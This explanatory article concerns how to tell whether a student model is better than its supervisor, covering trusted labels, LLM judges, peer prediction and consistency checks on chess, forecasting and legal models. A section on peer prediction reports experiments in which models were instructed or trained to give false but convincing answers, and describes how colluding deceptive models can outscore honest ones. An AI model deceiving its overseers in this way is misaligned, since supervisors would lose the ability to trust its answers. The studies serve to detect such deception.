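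### Settling the sign with trusted labels

The unknown term $\langle f, g-h\rangle$ is an average, so we can estimate it from a random sample of questions with trusted labels. For each question, we multiply the label by the difference between the supervisor's and the student's answers, then average the products. We can compute the rest of the formula from unlabeled questions.

A single correct label is enough to distinguish Li and Cai's two worlds. If $v$ is the difference between the two answers, the product of $v$ and the label is positive in the first world ($\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac32$) and negative in the second ($-\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac32$).

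We need more labels if the truth could be anything, rather than one of only two possible worlds. In the world where the gain is −1, Li and Cai's bound then implies that eight exact labels are enough to estimate the sign of the gain correctly with a probability of at least 95%. If the labels contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the number rises to 37. If the gain were also ten times smaller, we would need about 3,700 labels, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gain.

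Testing several supervisors at once need not take many more labels than testing one. Li and Cai simulated tests in which all the signs had to be right at least 90% of the time. When every comparison depended on the same unknown average, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When the averages were unrelated, the number grew from 175 to 749.

A random sample may also miss the questions on which student and supervisor differ. If these make up 1% of the total, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including none of them. Li and Cai consider only labels for randomly drawn questions. But the product is zero wherever the two models give the same answer, whatever the label, so an evaluator who can choose what to label should label the questions on which they disagree.

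For yes/no questions, we only need labels to determine whether the student is right on more than half of the questions where the two models disagree. Suppose there are several thousand such questions, and experts find the correct answers to 40 of them, drawn at random. If the student is right on 28 of the 40, it is very probably superior, because a student that was right on only half of the disagreements would do this well less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes nothing about what the student can express or how it was trained, but it does require that experts can find the correct answers and that they sample from the questions on which people want to trust the student, not just those that are easy to check.

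### A judge that treats both models alike

Where nobody can supply correct labels, an unreliable judge may still be able to rank the two models. Suppose that a judge marks each answer right or wrong, approving a share $\alpha$ of the correct answers and a share $\beta$ of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the share of its answers that the judge approves is

$$\alpha a + \beta(1-a) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,a.$$

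If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and both are the same for student and supervisor, the model with more approved answers is more accurate, and we don't need to know either number to tell. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a student with 60% accuracy gets 58% approval and a supervisor with 50% accuracy gets 55%. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that these two conditions are enough to rank any number of models, though not to determine how accurate any of them is.

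The condition that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ rules out a judge that has right and wrong reversed. The other condition is harder to meet. If the judge approves 50% of the supervisor's wrong answers instead of 40%, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the supervisor, the supervisor's approval rate rises to 60%, above that of the better student. The supervisor can't be the judge, since it would normally approve all of its own answers, right or wrong. Vossler and colleagues allow for judges that favor their own answers, but then they need at least two judges and four candidates.

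The result also fails when the judge can give more than two marks. Suppose the judge gives model A the lowest, middle and highest of three marks on 40%, 20% and 40% of its answers, and model B on 10%, 80% and 10%. On a scale from 1 to 3, both average 2. If the judge is strict, and gives the middle mark to a fifth of the answers that deserve the highest, the true averages are 2.10 for A and 2.03 for B. If the judge is lenient, and gives the middle mark to a fifth of the answers that deserve the lowest, the true averages are 1.90 for A and 1.98 for B. So A is better if the judge is strict and B is better if the judge is lenient, although the marks are the same. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more marks, some rankings cannot be determined even with infinite data.

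When several judges compare answers in pairs, researchers can also estimate the models' quality and the judges' reliability together. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* does this with a statistical model in which some judges are better than others at telling good answers from bad ones. If the judges behave as the statistical model assumes, the estimates converge to the right values as the data grow. But if researchers combine the judgments in a way that doesn't fit how the judges behave, more data can make them more confident in a wrong ranking.

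### Peer prediction

Peer prediction works without a judge of quality. Economists and computer scientists developed it to pay people for honest answers that nobody can verify, such as opinions about who won a debate. In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) assign three people the roles of *expert*, *target* and *source*. The expert predicts the target's answer, first unaided and then after hearing the source's answer. The more the source's answer improves the prediction, the more the source is paid.

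Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Each participant takes a turn as source and as target for every other participant, and a separate language model, which may be much smaller, serves as the expert. If $A_i$ is the answer of participant $i$ and $P$ stands for the expert's probabilities, then

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{t \neq i} \big[\log P(A_t \mid A_i) - \log P(A_t)\big].$$

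For example, if the expert raises the probability of the target's actual answer from 50% to 68%, the source's score is $\ln(0.68/0.5) \approx 0.31$. If the expert lowers the probability, the score is negative. With several experts, the source's total is the sum of these scores.

The theorem behind the method assumes that every participant has an answer only it knows, and that all participants and experts share the same correct beliefs, called a common prior, about how these answers are related. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so no participant can raise its expected score by being the only one to depart from it. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This is because a participant's expected score under honest reporting equals the total mutual information between its answer and the others' answers, a measure of how much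 one answer reveals about another. Altering an answer before reporting it can reduce this information but can't increase it.

This theorem does not involve the correct answer to the question. Honesty means reporting one's own answer, so a model that reports a mistaken belief is still honest. Peer prediction therefore gives models a reason to state what they believe, but superiority depends on whether those beliefs are true.

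Even as a test of honesty, the method has a weakness similar to the flipped answer key. If everyone relabels their answers in the same way, for instance by saying yes for no and no for yes, they are paid exactly as much as for telling the truth. Schoenebeck and Yu exclude this kind of equilibrium from their guarantee, citing a proof from Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) that no mechanism can avoid it without some advance information about the common prior. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) contains a similar theorem but dismisses the danger in practice because people are exceedingly unlikely to coordinate on such a swap. That is plausible for strangers, but models that learned from the same data, or from each other, can make the same mistakes without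 coordinating.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a common prior is also unrealistic for models with different training data. They prove a second theorem for participants and experts whose differing beliefs are drawn from one population. In this setting, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pools are large and the beliefs don't vary too much. The required pool size depends on two constants, one for how strongly two participants' answers can be related and one for how far beliefs can differ. If these add up to 1 and there are four possible answers, the theorem requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by being dishonest. In their training experiment, they used four participants and one expert.

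### Three models, two of them wrong

Peer prediction can't rank a student and a supervisor on their own if the expert's probabilities are coherent. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_i) - \log P(A_t) = \log \frac{P(A_t, A_i)}{P(A_t)\,P(A_i)},$$

which stays the same when we swap $i$ and $t$. The student helps to predict the supervisor exactly as much as the supervisor helps to predict the student, so the two always tie. Qiu and colleagues report that in practice their method often tells an honest model from a deceptive one with only two participants. That is possible because the probabilities of a real language model need not be coherent, but under the assumptions of the first theorem there would be no difference to find.

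When a third model is used for scoring, the student outscores the supervisor if its answers better predict the third model's answers. This ranks the two correctly if the third model's mistakes are independent of theirs and all three are right more than half the time. Suppose that on yes/no questions the student is right 90% of the time, the supervisor 70% and the third model 80%. The student then agrees with the third model on 74% of the questions and the supervisor agrees with it on 62%, so the student scores higher on average.

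If the third model copies the supervisor's answer on some of the questions and answers independently on the rest, its agreement with the supervisor rises and its agreement with the student falls slightly. Once it copies on more than about 26% of the questions, it agrees with the supervisor more often than with the student. The supervisor then gets the higher score, although it still makes three times as many errors as the student.

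An expert that knows about shared mistakes could try to allow for them. For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is yes, and the student says yes while the supervisor and the third model say no. Before seeing their answers, the expert considers yes and no equally likely. The scores depend on what it expects of the three models on questions of this kind.

| What the expert expects | Student's score | Score of each of the others |
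|---|---|---|
| Each model is right 80% of the time, independently | −0.89 | −0.14 |
| The student is right 95% of the time, and the others are each wrong 80% of the time, independently | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| The same, but the others always give the same answer | 0.86 | 1.12 |

In the first row, the expert takes agreement as a sign of truth, so the student gets the lowest score for being the only one that is right. In the second row, the expert knows that the other two usually get this kind of question wrong. A yes from the student then raises the probability that the third model says no to 77%, whereas a no from the supervisor raises it only to 68%. Qiu and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. In the third row, the expert knows just as much about the mistakes, but the supervisor and the third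 model always agree, so each predicts the other perfectly and both beat the student. If the expert is already certain that both will say no, seeing any model's answer can't improve its predictions of them, and all three models score zero.

The second row isn't evidence that the student is right, either. Suppose the expert expects the opposite, that the student is wrong 95% of the time and the others are each right 80% of the time. None of the probabilities used in the scores change, so the scores don't change either. The student scores well because its answers are informative about the others' answers, and reliably wrong answers are as informative as reliably right ones.

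Before each prediction, Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers. An expert can learn from such examples which models tend to answer alike, but not which of them was right, because the examples contain no labels.

### How peer prediction performs on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. They required free-form answers with full reasoning and used the labels only to check the results. In one experiment, the participants were the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the expert was a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger versions tended to get higher scores. In another, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers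 with high peer prediction scores. It regained most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, which graded the answers directly, helped less.

To test peer prediction against deception, the researchers instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Surprisingly, peer prediction improved as the gap grew, and it worked well when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The trend held when the participants came from different model families, and when the deceptive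 model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than being told to lie.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm. In the formula, a weak expert starts with a poor prediction of the target's answer, so the source can do more to improve or worsen it.

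The pattern varies with the models used. Qiu and colleagues also counted how often an honest participant outscored its deceptive twin. This happened on only 44% of the questions, worse than chance, when the expert had 3 billion parameters and the participants had 7 billion. It happened on 81% when the expert was the larger model, with 7 billion parameters to the participants' 1.5 billion.

The scores also depend on the makeup of the pool. With four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favored honesty when one copy was deceptive, but favored deception when two or three were. With a smaller, 360-million-parameter expert, the scores still favored honesty when two copies were deceptive, but were mixed when three were. Deceptive participants can earn points by predicting one another, like the supervisor and the third model in the table above. A student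 and a supervisor that share mistakes could do the same without intending to deceive.

To support a claim of superiority, the scores would have to track correctness and not only honesty. Across fields, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. For individual answers, the highest correlation was 0.19, with an expert of half a billion parameters, and it fell to −0.16 with the 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues say these values are low because a continuous score can't correlate strongly with something that is either right or wrong. That explains why the correlations are small but not why the one with the larger expert is negative.

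## Consistency tests on chess engines, forecasters and legal models

A consistency check tests a model's answers against a rule that correct answers must satisfy, without a judge or a third model. Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to evaluating chess positions, forecasting events and making legal decisions, three tasks where people can't easily tell whether a single answer is right. The models were already better than any human at chess, but not at the other two tasks.

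### Chess

Most of the chess experiments used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. It gives each position a number between −1 and 1, which is its estimate of the result with best play: 1 is a win for the player to move, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Fluri and colleagues tested it against four rules:

- When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same.
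- Without pawns or castling, it makes no difference which way the board faces, so rotating or reflecting it should not change the evaluation.
- If White and Black swap their entire positions, each side's prospects swap too.
- After the engine plays the move it recommends, its evaluation should stay about the same.

The tests of three of the rules used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The tests of rotations and reflections needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they used 200,000 artificial positions in which each side had the same four pieces. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

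| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 amounts to 25 percentage points of winning probability if the chance of a draw stays the same. Leela's evaluations were inconsistent by more than this on about 180 of the artificial positions and after about 120 of its recommended moves.

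A violation of this kind also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the engine evaluates a position at 0.6 and the same position, rotated, at −0.2. The correct evaluation is the same for both, so the two errors add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.4 or more. The check doesn't reveal which evaluation is wrong, and both may be.

Sometimes knowledge of chess can show which output is wrong. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played. The move was a blunder that allowed White to go for mate, so the later evaluation was right and the recommendation was wrong. The 68% was not necessarily wrong, because Black may have had a better move.

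### Random and guided search for violations

Leela looks ahead by exploring possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many positions, or nodes, it explores. The results above are for 400 nodes. With a single node, Leela doesn't look ahead at all, and 3.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, about a hundred times as many as with 400 nodes.

Beyond that point, consistency improved more slowly than search grew. Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the violation. For instance, the share of positions with differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%.

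The search method matters more as violations become rarer. Fluri and colleagues compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from 1,000 random boards, keeps those where the engine's evaluations are most inconsistent, and swaps and moves their pieces to produce the next generation. They tested 50,000 positions with each method, running Leela at 1,600 nodes.

Differences above 0.05 appeared in 15.0% of the randomly sampled positions and 8.9% of the algorithm's. But the algorithm found nine times as many differences above 0.75 (0.09% against 0.01%). A second run found about twenty times as many, including a difference of more than 1, which random sampling had not found. Someone who relied on the random sample would have concluded that Leela never contradicts itself by that much.

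### Why the violations don't make the engines worse

Fluri and colleagues did not run the same checks on human players, but doing so would have shown little about whether engines are superior, because a player who called every position a draw would pass all four. We know engines are superior because they win games. The result of a game is a label that anyone can see from the board, although it applies to a long series of decisions and not to any one of them.

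Fluri and colleagues also compared the consistency of two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, at about equal playing strength. One version evaluates positions with a neural network, and the other uses an older formula designed by human experts. They allowed the older version about 50 times as much search, so that both versions were about as strong as Leela. Swapping the sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural version and 1.4% for the older one.

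With equal search, the older version would lose a large majority of its games to the neural one. Yet it did slightly better on recommended moves, with differences above 0.25 in 4.4% of positions, compared with 5.1% for the neural version. On rotated and reflected boards it did much worse, at 12.4% compared with 3.6%. The two checks therefore rank the engines in opposite orders, and only the ranking from rotated and reflected boards matches the expected game results.

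### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters on 380 questions in 1,220 variants, most about events still years away. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| What correct answers must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
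| Paraphrase: four wordings of one question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity: a sprint record can't get slower over the years, and a running total can't fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did far better on every check except Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors even in much more capable models. But part of the contrast comes from how the checks are scored. Both sides of Bayes' rule equal the probability that $A$ and $B$ both happen, and the score is the square root of the difference between them, so a difference of 0.04 is enough for a strong violation. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and, if it does, an 80% chance of also winning the popular vote. This implies a 40% chance of winning both. If the model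 also gives the party a 50% chance of winning the popular vote and, if it does, a 70% chance of winning the presidency, the implied chance of winning both is 35%. The score is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$, a strong violation. In the negation check, probabilities for an event and its negation that add up to 105% would score only 0.05.

Chance explains only a small part of the violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, its answers were strongly inconsistent in about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

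A single forecast is harder to call wrong than a chess evaluation, since an event with a probability of 60% may or may not happen. But a consistency violation proves that the forecaster could have done better. The earlier forecaster, which gives both rain and no rain 60%, has a total squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains. Had it given each 50%, the total would have been 0.50 either way. The guaranteed improvement is tiny, and we can't tell from the violation whether the forecaster should be more or less confident of rain.

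In some cases the responses showed which answer was wrong. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures were mistakes in handling the question rather than in forecasting. The model either overlooked the word "not" or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event.

### Newer forecasters

Today's models mostly pass the simplest of these checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that the probabilities they gave to a set of alternatives typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%. Harder checks still expose contradictions. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a factory will close, and the model has to judge from their records how careful they are. In separate sessions, it estimates the probability that the factory will close, the probability that one newspaper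 is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct values are 25.8% for a careful newspaper, 11.4% for closure if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. Together they give

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307,$$

which should match the direct estimate.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models' estimates were less consistent, and some remained inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. More reasoning on a given question had no measurable effect on consistency, whereas more search in chess did.

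Because these items have exact answers, Potash could also check which of two conflicting estimates was wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, compared with only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without labels, a supervisor could not determine which pattern a new student follows, so it could not use the contradiction to correct the student's estimates.

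Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the last makes a profit of 0.011 whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest such profit as their measure of incoherence. It is also a lower bound on the model's largest error on any question, because the correct probabilities are coherent.

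The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and more capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent on these questions than GPT-OSS-120B.

Even GPT-OSS-120B's result depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 at once, the incoherence almost vanished. It grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a statement that the user felt optimistic, could raise it tenfold. A low incoherence score therefore applies to the conditions tested, and a tester looking for contradictions should vary them.

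### Legal decisions

The first legal model that Fluri and colleagues tested predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, and it was right on about 82% of test cases. They had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact in a case and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. When they picked the fact at random, the verdict changed only if the model's original prediction was borderline. When they picked the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, but only 7% of its "violation" verdicts did. As in chess, a search that used information about the model found failures that random testing missed.

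When a model's verdict flips between a real case and its paraphrase, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The model may have judged the real case correctly and failed only on the paraphrase.

In the other legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release suspects on bail. For each of 1,560 real suspects, Fluri and colleagues created ten variants that differed only in having a better or worse criminal record. They report violations in 78 cases (5%) and describe these as denials of bail that changed when the record got worse. This description overstates the result, because the count includes changes to "undecided". Only ten decisions were reversed outright. In three of them, the model denied bail but would have granted it with a worse record. In the other seven, it granted bail but would have denied it, presumably with a better record.

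This test assumes that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect. Suppose the model denies bail to someone with two prior convictions but grants it to the same person with three. If bail is right in both cases, the denial was wrong. If it is right in neither, the release was wrong. If it is right only with two convictions, both decisions were wrong. The violation therefore proves at least one error, but it doesn't show whether the model is too harsh or too lenient.

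GPT-3.5-turbo was much more consistent in its bail decisions than in its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of facts given about each suspect, which makes a simple rule easy to follow. They add that decisions made by such a rule may still be legally wrong.

### Consistency and model size

Several studies find that larger models are more consistent. If this were always true, consistency might serve as a rough sign of ability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions in different words. The models included six versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest of these answered 48% of grade-school math problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, compared with 16% for the largest. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) also reports that accuracy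 and consistency both rise with size, although its most accurate models on one benchmark reached only 59.7% consistency. In Potash's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 contradicted itself about three times as much as the larger Opus 5.5.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 12 models and finds no systematic relation between a model's size and how stable its beliefs are.

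A model can also become more consistent by giving fewer definite answers. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) finds that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model violated the negation rule less than a 1-billion-parameter one because it abstained more, not because it reasoned better. In an extreme example from Faghih and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results on only 4% of a set of difficult factual questions, against 30% for GPT-4.1. But the Llama model declined to answer about 95% of the time and was right on less than 1% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 was right on 38%.

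Extreme confidence can have the same effect as abstention. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain of one exact outcome is perfectly coherent, however absurd the outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models look increasingly coherent partly because they become "more confidently degenerate", and that its measure can't distinguish this from a real gain in coherence.

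Some apparent tests of consistency measure accuracy. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right, but GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions and the smaller model for 60.3%. This gap shows that the smaller model is less reliable, but measuring it required labels. A model that got all five versions of every question wrong would score zero, even if its answers were consistent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about words like "all" and "some". If it had done so on every version of a question, a label-free check would have found no contradiction.

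Consistency can even fall as models grow. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from three families, none of them yet trained to follow instructions. A model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" should also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". For Google's Gemma 3, the share of such implications on which the model did better than chance fell from 80% at 270 million parameters to 45% at 12 billion. The share also fell in the Llama and Qwen families, while results on negation hardly changed with size.

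Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models reason worse, and their scoring rule supports the warning. If a model gives the premise a probability $p$ and the conclusion a probability $c$, its score is

$$1 - p(1-c),$$

and it passes if this exceeds 0.75, the score of a model that gives both statements 50%. A model that gives the premise 20% and the conclusion 0% scores 0.80 and passes. A model that gives them 90% and 70% scores 0.73 and fails, although both statements are true and it is far closer to the truth on each. Some small models may pass simply because they don't know that golden retrievers are dogs.

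This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Gemma models also more often gave a conclusion a lower probability than its premise, which is incoherent whatever a model believes. But Richardson and colleagues derive these probabilities from the probability the model gives a particular next word. Even after they rescale for the number of plausible alternatives, a model with a better command of English may still give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal" while treating all dogs as mammals.

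### False violations and models that pass

Chess rules are exact, but a paraphrase may change the meaning of a question, and then two different answers can both be right. One example in Fluri and colleagues' paper asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. Its supposed paraphrase asks about 100 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded. A careful forecaster should give the second question a higher probability, but the check would count this as a violation. Fluri and colleagues filtered their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some invalid ones. Faghih and colleagues screened theirs with two other models, and human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of the question pairs, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing.

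False violations are common when the rewriting is less careful. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 rules (for example, a paraphrase should not change the answer). The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were genuine. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that the share of false violations ranged from 0 to 70% depending on the rule and the task. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a misspelling or paraphrase can change the meaning of a text, and that two different answers can both be acceptable.

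False violations matter most for the best models, because they make up a larger share of the violations reported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs of questions are invalid and each produces a reported violation. If a weak model also contradicts itself on 200 valid pairs, 80% of its reported violations are genuine. If a strong model contradicts itself on only 10 valid pairs, 17% are genuine. Someone then has to examine the violations one by one, and Fluri and colleagues expect this will require humans or models that people already trust.

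They also warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple consistency checks. Their own tests illustrate one reason, since GPT-4 helped write some of the forecasting questions they then used to test it. It may pass on such a question only because the question is familiar, although any contradiction is a real error whoever wrote the question.

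## Experiments that compare consistency with the correct answers

Researchers can measure a model's consistency without labels, but they need labels to find out how well consistency tracks accuracy. Several groups have therefore run consistency checks on questions whose correct answers they knew or would soon learn. In most of these experiments, consistent answers were right more often than inconsistent ones, by a margin that depended on the check, the model and the subject.

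### Measuring inconsistency by arbitrage

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate scoring formulas of Fluri and colleagues with a single measure, the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts (arbitrage). Andrews and Sarkar also measure this profit, but their bets work differently.

The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in an imaginary market. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $q$ receives $\ln\frac{q}{p}$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

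Take the forecaster that gives both rain and no rain 60%. The trader moves both prices to 50%. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the trader loses a little on that one and gains a little more on the other:

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx -0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.$$

The trader makes about four cents whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what the trader could make if the forecaster gave an event 50% and its opposite 60%. A contradiction of the same size allows a larger profit when a probability is near 0 or 100%. For example, probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. Because profit measures every check in the same unit, we can add up the results of different checks.

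### Ten checks and the outcomes

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They collected 242 questions from the prediction sites Manifold and Metaculus and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the events took place after the models' training data ended, and all the questions had resolved by late August 2024. They used GPT-4o to turn the questions into logically connected sets, and had each tested model forecast every question in a set separately.

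The researchers measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers excluded forecasters that scored above 0.25, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

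The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with worse contradictions also tended to make worse forecasts.

| What consistent forecasts must satisfy | Prediction sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A) + P(\text{not }A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
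| If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$ | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B)$ is within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
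| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| $P(A)$ equals the average of $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(A \mid \text{not }B)$, weighted by the probability of $B$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.92 would be high enough to rank forecasters by. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, the more consistent of two randomly chosen forecasters is the more accurate about 87% of the time. The correlation for all ten checks on the news questions was 0.49, which lowers this to 66%. But 0.92 is the best of twenty results from a small group of forecasters, so some of it is probably luck. The same check reached 0.71 on the news questions, which would put about 75% of pairs in the right order.

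A forecaster that knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the rule that splits "$A$ or $B$" into two exclusive parts and both rules that multiply conditional probabilities. These three checks have the highest correlations on the news questions, which may be partly because a forecaster can't pass them this way, although the first did poorly on the questions from prediction sites.

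Even good forecasters often failed the consistency checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, exceeded the threshold on more than half of the negation pairs. A supervisor who rejected every forecaster with a violation would have rejected all of them, so only the size and frequency of the violations could provide a useful signal.

### Why the correlation may not hold for a stronger forecaster

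Filling in the table required knowing the outcomes, and it isn't obvious in advance which checks will be informative. For example, a supervisor might have learned from the prediction sites that negation failures correlate with bad forecasts. Ranking the same models on the news questions by their negation failures would then have put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and can't guarantee that the trend will hold for future ones. They attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and better at forecasting. Results from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, support this explanation. The models' error rates on its college-level questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten consistency checks together. If general ability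 produces the correlation, anything that changes consistency without changing ability will weaken it. For example, adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably make them more accurate.

A student that is more capable than its supervisor may also be more capable than any model whose consistency has been compared with its accuracy. The models in this experiment were all from 2024. Potash found that today's strongest models rarely violate the simple rules by much, so scores on these checks vary less and less, which makes it harder to distinguish good forecasters from better ones.

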